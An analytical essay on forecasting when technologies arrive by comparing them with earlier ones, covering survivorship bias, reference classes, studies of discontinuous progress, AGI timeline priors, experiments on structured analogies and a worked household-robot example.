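A forecaster who can choose freely among earlier technologies can get almost any waiting time. The IBM PC came six years after the Altair kit, while Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area 39 years after Dickmanns's autobahn drive. Comparing the new capability with many technologies instead of one leaves less room for choice, but only if the list includes technologies that never arrived.

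### Technologies that never arrived

Survivorship bias makes the wait for a new capability look short, as an invented example of ten technologies shows. Five came into wide use 8, 12, 15, 20 and 30 years after their first demonstrations. The other five were still not in wide use when the forecaster last checked, 25, 25, 40, 40 and 50 years after theirs. A forecaster who remembers only the successes gets a median of 15 years, which is too short because the slowest technologies are the least likely to have come into wide use yet.

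The unfinished cases can't simply go into the median at their present ages, because a technology that has gone 50 years without success will take more than 50. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and many of them use the Kaplan–Meier method. It counts each case for as long as someone observed it. The share still unfinished after *t* years is

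*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*)

where *nᵢ* is the number of technologies still waiting just before a success, *dᵢ* is the number that succeed at that point, and the product covers every success up to year *t*.

| Year | Still waiting just before | Successes | Share unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 12 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 25 | 6 | 0 (two leave the count) | 60% |
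| 30 | 4 | 1 | 45% |

Nobody knows what happened to two of the technologies after year 25, so only four remain in the count at year 30. One of the four succeeds that year, which multiplies the unfinished share by three-quarters and brings it down to 45%. Because the share is now below half, the median wait is 30 years, twice the estimate from the successes alone. The share stays at 45% until the records end at year 50, and the data don't show when the remaining technologies will arrive, or whether they will.

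One forgotten failure can change the result. If the list had included an eleventh technology, still unfinished after 50 years, the share unfinished after year 30 would be 7/11 × 4/5, or 51%. The median would then be more than 30 years, but the records would not be enough to determine it.

The method also assumes that cases leaving the count have the same prospects as those that stay. This is reasonable for a technology that engineers are still working on, but not for one they have abandoned. If they had abandoned both of the 25-year cases, the forecaster should keep them in the count as permanent failures. Six technologies would then be waiting at year 30, and the unfinished share would drop to exactly 50%.

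Failed technologies are hard to list because people stop talking about them. Brooks notes that all the companies formed to commercialise Hyperloop, a scheme for sending passengers through tubes at very high speed, have shut down. He also recalls the excitement over molecular nanotechnology, which was supposed to produce machines the size of molecules, and over expert systems, programs that were supposed to capture specialists' knowledge and let companies lay off the specialists. People who compare a new capability with the personal computer rarely mention any of these.

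It isn't obvious how to enter Hyperloop, expert systems and nanotechnology in a table like the one above. The Hyperloop companies failed as businesses, but another company could try again. Expert systems worked well enough for some companies to use them, so they count as a success if the milestone is commercial use and as a failure if it is replacing the experts. Brooks remembers a trouser maker advertising the nanotechnology in its trousers, so a forecaster who relied on the word alone would record nanotechnology as already on sale.

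Brooks's own time scales have this weakness too. His estimate of 20 years or more from a well-engineered product to mass adoption comes from products such as Linux that people adopted or are still adopting. He mentions the failures in the same essay but gives no intervals for them. His figure may be a fair guide to how long success takes, but it doesn't measure how likely success is.

### From one case to a class

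In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways of forecasting a project. Forecasters who take the inside view start from the project's details, such as its plan and the likely obstacles. Those who take the outside view ignore most of those details and look at the results of "a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". For instance, a team writing a school curriculum could estimate how long each chapter will take, or find out how long other teams took to write theirs.

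Experiments on everyday tasks favour the outside view. *Inside/Outside View*, a reference article, describes a study in which some students had to imagine when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while students who had not done this expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. In another study, students finished a task one day before the deadline on average, as they said they had with similar tasks in the past.

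For a student who has done Christmas shopping before, it is fairly clear which earlier occasions to count, but the choice is less clear for a household robot because it belongs to many classes. It is a home appliance, a robot, a machine that could injure a child and a product that investors have heard promises about, and each class has a different record. A narrower class contains cases more like the new technology, but fewer of them. "Home appliances" contains dozens of cases, most of which did not need to recognise objects such as cups, while "autonomous machines that handle household objects" contains hardly any that have succeeded.

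Statistics can't settle which class of earlier technologies to use, because the data for each class may be sound. The forecaster still has to argue that the class shares whatever determines how long the new capability will take. A class does show how much outcomes vary, whereas a single earlier technology gives only one number, which can't show whether the next technology is likely to take half as long or five times as long.

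### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, assembled one of the largest collections of technological histories for this purpose. It wanted to know how often progress suddenly leaps ahead of its past trend, because a leap would make most forecasts based on that trend far too late. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

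The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year, and now reaches 800 with a new machine. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the machine arrived 95 years early. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

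They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced these 14. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun, 1918
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919
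- the George Washington Bridge, 1931
- nuclear weapons, 1945
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957
- a superconductor that works at over 90 kelvin, 1987

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one, so they describe this figure as a loose upper bound on the base rate for technology in general.

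The results depended heavily on the choice of measure. The telegraph of 1858 was an enormous advance for a message of 140 characters, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up.

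The assumed shape of the trend also matters. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing steadily or exponentially. But warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for all ships, had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that fits that growth it was only 11 to 13 years early. The ship was also a commercial failure that never filled its holds, so a forecaster watching ship size would have seen a breakthrough that most shipping companies had no use for. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for 40 years.

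In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid biased selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose compilers weren't looking for discontinuities. After reading about each one, he judged that 12, or 24%, had shown a big discontinuity. He relied on judgement instead of measurements, and acknowledged that his interest in the subject might make him see too many discontinuities. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the figure to 8%.

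AI Impacts replied that its 32% applied only to cases that had already passed two rounds of selection. The group had investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies and found discontinuities in three. Both projects therefore indicate that big jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare, although neither provides a good estimate of the rate.

For the technologies that did jump, Sempere calculated an average wait of 88 years, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. He converted this to a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that will jump at some point, then multiplied by the roughly 10% chance that a technology ever jumps, which gives 0.1% a year. Using the 1% figure for every technology would have repeated the error of counting only successes.

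### How long ambitious research takes

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used reference classes to estimate when AGI will arrive. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He wanted an estimate that did not depend on anyone's opinion of current AI, so he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and has since heard only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet.

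In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year is 1/*N*, then after *n* years of failure Davidson's preferred rule lowers it to 1/(*N* + *n*). Multiplying the chances of failure for the next *m* years makes most of the terms cancel, and the chance of at least one success is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *N* = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for events about which one knows nothing. After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, it gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20%, that AGI arrives between 2021 and 2036. But it would also have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson considered this far too high and looked to history for a better value of *N*.

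He used four reference classes. The last column of this table applies the formula to his values.

| Reference class | First-year chance Davidson inferred | Implied chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Above 0.5%; 4.2% or 12% |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% |
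| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson thought they were the least relevant because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The class of ambitious technologies seemed the most relevant to him, but it produced estimates that differ by a factor of 60. The projects under way in 2020 serve as a check on the method, which would be flawed if it also predicted that several other transformative technologies would arrive within a decade.

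Davidson's evidence for the class of ambitious technologies was a list of 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. He admitted the selection bias, and in reply to a reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing his work, he acknowledged that the list omits "the many failed projects". He tried to correct for this in his conservative estimate, which gives a 25% chance of success within 100 years. At least six of the 11 took 75 years or less, so if only a quarter of all such projects succeed within a century, there must have been at least 24 projects, and the list omits at least 13. That figure may be about right, but nobody has counted the omitted projects.

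His final estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. This was higher than the 4.2% from the simple version mainly because he also defined trials by researchers' work and by the computing power used in AI. Both were growing quickly, so he expected the coming years to contain many more trials than earlier ones. He weighted the versions by intuition and said that others using the same framework would get different results.

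The calculation also shows that a long record of failure may lower the estimated chance of success only slightly. If the first-year chance is 1/300, 64 years without success reduce the yearly chance to 1/364. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036 therefore can't justify this just by saying that researchers have been trying since 1956. They would need to have expected a wait of many centuries from the start, or have evidence about AI itself.

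### Whether unlike cases can share a cause

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about reference classes for two decades. In a mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Yudkowsky wrote that an outside view needs cases that are almost interchangeable, like repeated rolls of the same die. He thought that no past situation was similar enough to AI, and that people usually pick an analogy after deciding what it should prove.

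Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that useful comparisons don't need such a strict condition. He suggested looking at earlier predictions of events that the predictor called too different from anything before to allow comparison. This is a clever choice, because insisting that AI is unique puts a prediction about it in the same class. But these predictions are grouped by how people described the future, and the technologies involved may have nothing in common that affects how fast they develop.

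Yudkowsky later called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps responding with a class that supports its own conclusion. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he objected to people who name a class and then refuse to discuss the details of the case. Someone countered in the discussion of that essay that people nearly always find reasons why their own case is exceptional, as they did when they claimed the old rules no longer applied to dot-com companies.

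Yudkowsky accepted the outside view when a forecaster has a dozen examples that differ from the new case no more than they differ from one another. Past Christmas shopping trips pass this test as a guide to the next one. But taken literally, a group made up of pyramids, telegraphs and superconductors might pass too, because they differ so much from one another that almost any new case would differ no more. The test works only if the examples must also share a relevant cause.

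Paul Christiano, who lost the bets on driverless taxis, thinks there is such a cause. When he and Yudkowsky debated AI progress in 2021, Yudkowsky denied that the lengths of bridges had anything to do with AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part, said that in both cases many people are working hard to improve something, and the history shows how often one of them finds an idea that puts them far ahead of everyone else. Christiano expected this to become rarer as a field grows, because a small team is less likely to find something big that thousands of others have missed.

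On this view, big jumps should occur mainly in measures that few people are trying to improve. The first aeroplanes were a great advance in powered flight but made little immediate difference to the cost of travel, which was what most of the transport industry cared about. AI Impacts' data give this some support. The 16 measures of a product's secondary features, as opposed to its overall performance or value, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. However, Grace warned that jumps in such features may just be easier to notice and measure.

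Christiano acknowledged that one case from the history of AI counts against his view. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reported matching earlier translation systems with far less computing. Christiano read the saving as about tenfold for English to French and a hundredfold for English to German. He found this surprising and said that further gains of that size from small teams would be strong evidence against his view.

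Yudkowsky's deeper complaint was that such histories are easy to write afterwards. Once the Wright brothers had flown, anyone could fit their aeroplane into a story about engines or travel, but he doubted that people reasoning this way beforehand would have predicted it. He and Christiano had trouble finding short-term bets to settle the matter, because both would forecast the next few years by extending the same graphs. They disagreed mainly about what would happen once extending the graphs no longer gave good forecasts, which is also when a reference class would be most useful.

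Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on birds and aeroplanes, thinks people now use the term "outside view" for too many different things. His *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists some of them, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The experiments on the outside view tested something much narrower, so they don't support a gut feeling that someone calls an outside view.

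Kokotajlo recommended saying which method one is using, and described analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since the sample can be small and the similarities weak. By that description, "self-driving cars took decades" is an analogy, while Davidson's 11 technologies are an attempt at a reference class. Kokotajlo cited Davidson's classes as an example of someone using the phrase "outside view" with actual data behind it. His advice lets a critic ask for the list of cases and look for failed technologies that were left out, though it won't settle which class is right.

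### A technology that helps to build its successor

AI may be able to do some of the research that improves AI. A forecaster might reasonably doubt that any earlier technology is a guide to that, but there are partial precedents. Machine-builders have long used lathes to make parts for more accurate lathes, and engineers have for decades used computers to design computer chips.

Suppose that the first doubling of some ability takes *T* years and that each later doubling takes *q* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

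*T*(1 − *qⁿ*) / (1 − *q*)

years. If *T* is one year and nothing changes (*q* = 1), ten doublings take ten years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they take 6.5 years, and if each takes 10% more, they take about 16. Help from the technology pushes *q* down, while the growing difficulty of each further improvement pushes it up.

Computer chips are a useful precedent because the computers engineers used to design them kept getting better, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at about the same rate, every two years, for several decades. If better tools were enough to make progress accelerate, the doublings should have come faster and faster. Presumably they didn't because each one was harder to achieve than the last and people still had to do much of the work.

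That last condition may not hold for AI. If AI takes over work that used to fill a share *s* of research time, and does it *k* times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose writing code takes 40% of researchers' time and AI does it ten times as fast. Research then goes about 1.6 times as fast, and would go only 1.7 times as fast if AI wrote code instantly. If AI did 95% of all research work at ten times human speed, research would go 6.9 times as fast. Lathes and chip-design software are precedents for the low end of this range, where people remain the bottleneck, but no earlier technology has come near the high end.

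The formula also applies to claims about AI's share of the work. That share has to be measured by how much time the work took before AI, and time spent checking the AI's work has to be counted too. A company whose AI writes nearly all its code may have sped up its research only slightly if its researchers spend most of their time choosing experiments and waiting for results.

METR's time horizons for software have doubled faster since 2024 than before, but this doesn't show that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Companies also spent much more on computers and staff, which could also explain the faster doubling. To isolate AI's contribution, someone would have to compare similar research teams working with and without it.

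Some participants in the debate would use a different class. Yudkowsky compares AGI with the appearance of human intelligence, which transformed the world without following any trend in the abilities of other animals. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the 2021 discussion, replied that human abilities may come more from larger brains and accumulated culture than from one fundamental innovation. Even if Yudkowsky is right, forecasters cannot get a usable interval from a single case that took millions of years to evolve.

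Sempere warned that his estimates might apply only while humans do the research. Davidson's method partly addresses this problem because it lets forecasters measure past efforts in researcher-years instead of calendar years. If AI adds the equivalent of thousands of researchers, a project could complete the researcher-years that history suggests it needs in much less time. Forecasters would still have to decide how many human researcher-years a year of AI work is worth, and they can't get that figure from the history of earlier technologies.

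## How accurate forecasts by analogy have been

When Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong designed the structured analogies method, they could find almost no evidence on whether forecasting by analogy works. They searched the research literature and wrote to two mailing lists with a combined 857 members, according to their working paper *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004). The only relevant study they found had asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take. Those who first recalled similar situations were less over-optimistic and were twice as likely to finish before the time they had estimated.

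### Eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong then tested their procedure on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that experts might have recognised, kept each description to at most two pages, and listed three to six possible outcomes for each.

Green and Armstrong recruited experts by email. Some chose the outcome they thought most likely. Others followed the structured procedure, rating each earlier case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast. For example, one expert compared a hostile bid for a phone company with a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The forecast, based only on the bank takeover, was that the bid would succeed at about the price offered.

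The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid for a phone company | 25 | 0 (8) | 8 (12) |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 (20) | 27 (11) |
| Sports players' pay | 25 | 18 (11) | 57 (14) |
| Employee's complaint about a downgraded job | 25 | 31 (13) | 36 (14) |
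| Investment in new factories | 33 | 36 (14) | 38 (8) |
| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 (17) | 50 (12) |
| Dam | 33 | 50 (8) | 92 (12) |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 (15) | 57 (14) |
| Average of the eight | 28 | 32 (106) | 46 (97) |

The final version of the study, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), gives the same averages. Unaided experts hardly beat chance, and structured analogies did better on seven of the eight conflicts. But the players' pay dispute and the dam account for most of the improvement. Without those two conflicts, the averages are 31% for unaided experts and 36% for structured analogies. With only eight conflicts, a different selection could easily have produced a much larger or smaller gain.

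Experts who thought of two or more earlier cases were more accurate, at 56%, than those who thought of one, at 38%. Accuracy was highest, at 60%, among experts who had at least two cases and direct experience of the closest one, though that figure rests on 23 forecasts. The experts weren't assigned a number of cases to recall, so those who recalled more may have differed from the others in some other way. Long experience doesn't seem to explain the difference, since experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

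The fixed rule also improved accuracy. After listing their cases, the experts gave forecasts of their own, which were right 42% of the time. In 22 instances, an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own cases. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

Analogies may improve forecasts because people recall real cases. In a related study, *Value of Expertise For Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, novices had to imagine 100 similar situations and say how often each decision would occur, which did not make their forecasts more accurate.

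None of these results shows how well analogy predicts dates. The listed outcomes had no dates, so an expert could be right about the takeover without knowing when it would happen. Someone forecasting when a technology will arrive has no short list to choose from, and can be off by two years or by forty.

Green and Armstrong retell one story about forecasting a date, from Kahneman and Lovallo. Kahneman belonged to a team designing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. When he asked the most experienced member about similar teams, the man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The analogy was far more accurate than the team's own estimate, partly because the man remembered the failures, but this is a single anecdote, and people retell it because the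 analogy worked.

### A laptop subsidy and a space mission

In one later experiment, experts did forecast a length of time. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, recruited 55 experts to forecast the results of two policies in an EU country. One policy gave undergraduates up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. The experts were asked for four percentages, such as the percentage of people who would buy a laptop, and for the number of weeks before half the eligible students had joined the laptop scheme.

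Twenty experts worked unaided and 20 used a simpler version of structured analogies, in which they made the final forecast themselves. Ten took part in a two-round Delphi panel, and five met over dinner, compared earlier cases and agreed on a forecast. The average error across the five questions was 95% of the true value for the unaided experts, 87% for those using structured analogies, 69% for the Delphi panel and 43% for the dinner group.

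Analogies therefore reduced the error by about a twelfth, but increased it on two of the five questions. This was a weak test of the method because the experts recalled only about one earlier case per policy. The dinner group's result is more impressive, but it comes from one group of five highly expert people. In Green and Armstrong's experiment, experts who discussed the conflicts with others did no better than those who worked alone.

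The correct answer to the question about time was three and a half weeks. Unaided experts missed it by 7.5 weeks on average, and those using analogies by 5.1. But all the improvement came from the less expert participants, whose average error was 12 weeks without analogies and five with them. Among the more expert, the nine who worked unaided missed by only 1.9 weeks on average, while the eight who used analogies missed by 5.1. These groups are too small to show that analogies worsen the forecasts of people who know the subject, but the results don't support the idea that analogies help them predict timing.

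The experts also gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 38% of the time for unaided experts and 36% of the time for experts using analogies, so using analogies did not reduce their overconfidence.

In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (2022), Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised description of a European mission to another planet. The students forecast what share of its objectives the mission would achieve, choosing from five bands between 0–20% and 81–100%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The students were right 22.6% of the time unaided, 27.3% with analogies and 57.1% in groups that pooled their analogies.

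These percentages correspond to 12 of 53 students, 12 of 44 students and four of seven groups, although the paper counts 45 students and eight groups in the last two conditions. So the same number of students chose the right band with analogies as without, and the percentage rose because fewer took part. The groups also had other advantages, since their members had already answered the question twice and had laptops and an internet connection when they met. The study covered only one mission and asked one hard question, so it gives almost no evidence about analogies in general.

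### Predicting the sales of new gadgets

The best test of forecasting technologies by analogy deals with sales after a product's launch. In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) used 23 older products, such as camcorders and fax machines, to forecast American sales of 21 newer ones, such as digital cameras and smartphones.

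They relied on the Bass model, a standard description of how a new product spreads. It assumes that some people buy a product on their own initiative and others because they see people using it. If *m* people will eventually buy the product and *Y* of them have done so by the end of last year, the number of new buyers this year is

(*p* + *q* × *Y*/*m*) × (*m* − *Y*)

The first bracket is the share of remaining buyers who buy this year, where *p* measures independent buying and *q* measures imitation. The second is the number of people who have yet to buy. Suppose *m* is one million, *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.4. In the first year there are no earlier buyers to imitate, so 20,000 people buy the product. In the second year 2% of the market already has it, which raises the share to 2.8%, and about 27,000 people buy. Yearly sales rise until the ninth year and then fall as the remaining buyers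 run out, so total sales follow an S-shaped curve.

A product that hasn't gone on sale has no data for estimating *p* and *q*, so the forecaster borrows them from earlier products. Goodwin and his co-authors compared several ways of doing this. They scored the older products for similarity on 13 features, such as whether the product was portable and how many days an average earner had to work to buy it. They measured the forecast's error in a typical year as a percentage of the product's average annual sales.

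| Source of *p* and *q* | Average error |
|---|---|
| Published averages for consumer electronics, from two studies | 103% and 69% |
| One older product chosen at random | 69% |
| The most similar older product | 65% |
| The three most similar | 59% |
| The five most similar | 53% |
| All 23 older products | 53% |
| A statistical model based on the features | 54% |
| The best older product, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
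| The new product's own sales, also with hindsight | 14% |

Choosing the most similar product was barely better than choosing one at random, and the difference was not statistically significant. The similarity score treated every feature as equally important, whether or not it affected sales, which is a general problem with counting similarities. The statistical model gave the features different weights but did no better than averaging all 23 products. An older product with a similar sales curve usually existed, but none of these methods could reliably identify it beforehand.

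Using several products helped more than choosing carefully among them. When Goodwin and colleagues picked products at random, most of the improvement came from the first five or six. In Green and Armstrong's study, by contrast, combining all the experts' cases lowered accuracy to about 40%, from 46% with the closest case alone. One possible reason is that errors in numerical forecasts can cancel out, as when one earlier product spread faster than the new one and another spread more slowly, but a strike and a settlement can't be averaged.

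The newer products also spread faster than the older ones. The statistical model's estimates of *q* were too low by 0.26 on average. In the example above, raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.66 moves the peak from the ninth year to the seventh and increases its height by more than half. Forecasters in 1995 could not have predicted this change from the earlier products, however many they averaged.

Errors in real forecasts made at launch would probably have been larger, because the researchers took the eventual size of each market, *m*, from the new product's own sales, which nobody could have known at that point. Every product in the test had also gone on sale, so the results show how fast finished products spread but don't show how long engineers need to finish them.

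### Old forecasts of new technologies

Retrospective studies come closer to answering that question because they compare old technology forecasts with what happened. George Wise did this in 1976 for 18 areas, from computers to factory automation. According to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a section of the textbook Forecasting and Management of Technology, 18% of the 22 forecasts about housing were right, compared with 78% of the 18 about new materials. In the median area, 45% were right.

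The textbook calls 45% much better than chance, but nobody can tell whether it is a good score without knowing how bold the forecasts were. A forecast that people will still live in houses in 1970 is almost certain to be right, while a forecast of a city on the moon by then has almost no chance of being right.

Wise could only use forecasts that he could judge right or wrong, and many old forecasts are too ambiguous for that. He could have used "half of homes will have a robot by 1990" but not "robots will transform the home". The 45% therefore describes only people who made checkable forecasts. Vague forecasters might have done worse if pressed for a date, or they might have been vague because they sensibly doubted that they could give one.

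Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that only two of the nine forecast attributes they examined had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Asking experts worked well for predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods were better for predicting when. Forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early. Forecasts in government documents needed the most interpretation before the researchers could score them.

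Long-range forecasts can be accurate. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged them quite accurate. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, which is a reason to trust forecasts about robots less. *Long range subjective probability* examined geopolitical judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Accuracy fell as the experts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage over generalists.

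None of the three studies of technology reports the accuracy of forecasts by analogy separately. An analogy with a single earlier technology would usually count as a qualitative method, and Fye's results suggest that such methods are weakest at predicting dates. But the qualitative category also includes many forecasts made without analogy, so this result is only indirect evidence about analogy.

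### An illustration: a robot that tidies a strange home

The structured procedure can still be used to forecast a date. The example below uses invented ratings instead of ratings from experts, so it illustrates the procedure but isn't a forecast to rely on.

Suppose we want to forecast the year in which a robot on sale or for hire to the public will first tidy ten homes it has never seen. In each home it must put away 45 of 50 loose objects within two hours, break nothing and get no help from a remote operator. The starting milestone is the first convincing demonstration of the same ability, which this example dates to 2026. Anyone who thinks the demonstration came earlier, or is still to come, can shift all the results by the difference in years.

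The ratings, from 0 to 10, show how much each source case shares the target's bottleneck, assumed here to be reliably handling objects and rooms that nobody has prepared for the robot.

| Source case | Milestones | Years taken | Rating | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that drives anywhere without help | Freeway drive, 1987, to a product, not yet | More than 39 | 8 | After 2065 |
| Driverless taxi on mapped streets | Freeway drive, 1987, to public service, 2020 | 33 | 6 | 2059 |
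| Robot that maps its surroundings with cameras | Method, 1985, to practical use, about 2015 | About 30 | 5 | About 2056 |
| Language models | Transformer paper, 2017, to ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 | 4 | 2031 |
| Personal computer | Altair, 1975, to IBM PC, 1981 | 6 | 1 | 2032 |

The car that drives anywhere gets the highest rating because the question rules out remote help and mapping the home in advance. Waymo's taxis have remote help and maps made in advance. Mapping robots had to work in unfamiliar places but didn't have to pick anything up. Language models learn in a similar way to the newest robots, but their makers already had a vast supply of text from the internet. The main obstacle for personal computers was their price.

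Under Green and Armstrong's rule, the forecast comes from the highest-rated case, which gives "after 2065" with no upper limit. If the list had excluded unfinished technologies, this answer would have been missing and the taxi would have ranked first.

Google began funding work on self-driving cars in 2009. The car that can drive anywhere has taken more than 17 years since then, and the driverless taxi took 11. Adding those intervals to 2026 gives a date after 2043 based on the car and 2037 based on the taxi. If the question allowed remote help and advance mapping, the taxi would be the closest case, and the range would be 2037 to 2059.

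As the question stands, the closest case suggests some time after 2043, or after 2065 if counting from 1987. In the laptop experiment, ranges meant to be right nine times in ten were right less than four times in ten, which is a reason to make the range wider than feels natural. Extending the early end to the date implied by language models gives a range from 2031 to beyond 2065.

A range this wide won't help a company decide when to build a factory, but the table shows where two forecasters disagree. Someone who thinks that robots lack only training data, and that companies will soon collect enough, might rate language models 9, and the same rule would then give 2031. The two forecasters could agree on every date in the table and still differ by more than 30 years because of that one rating, so they would do better to argue about how much data a robot needs than about the history of cars.
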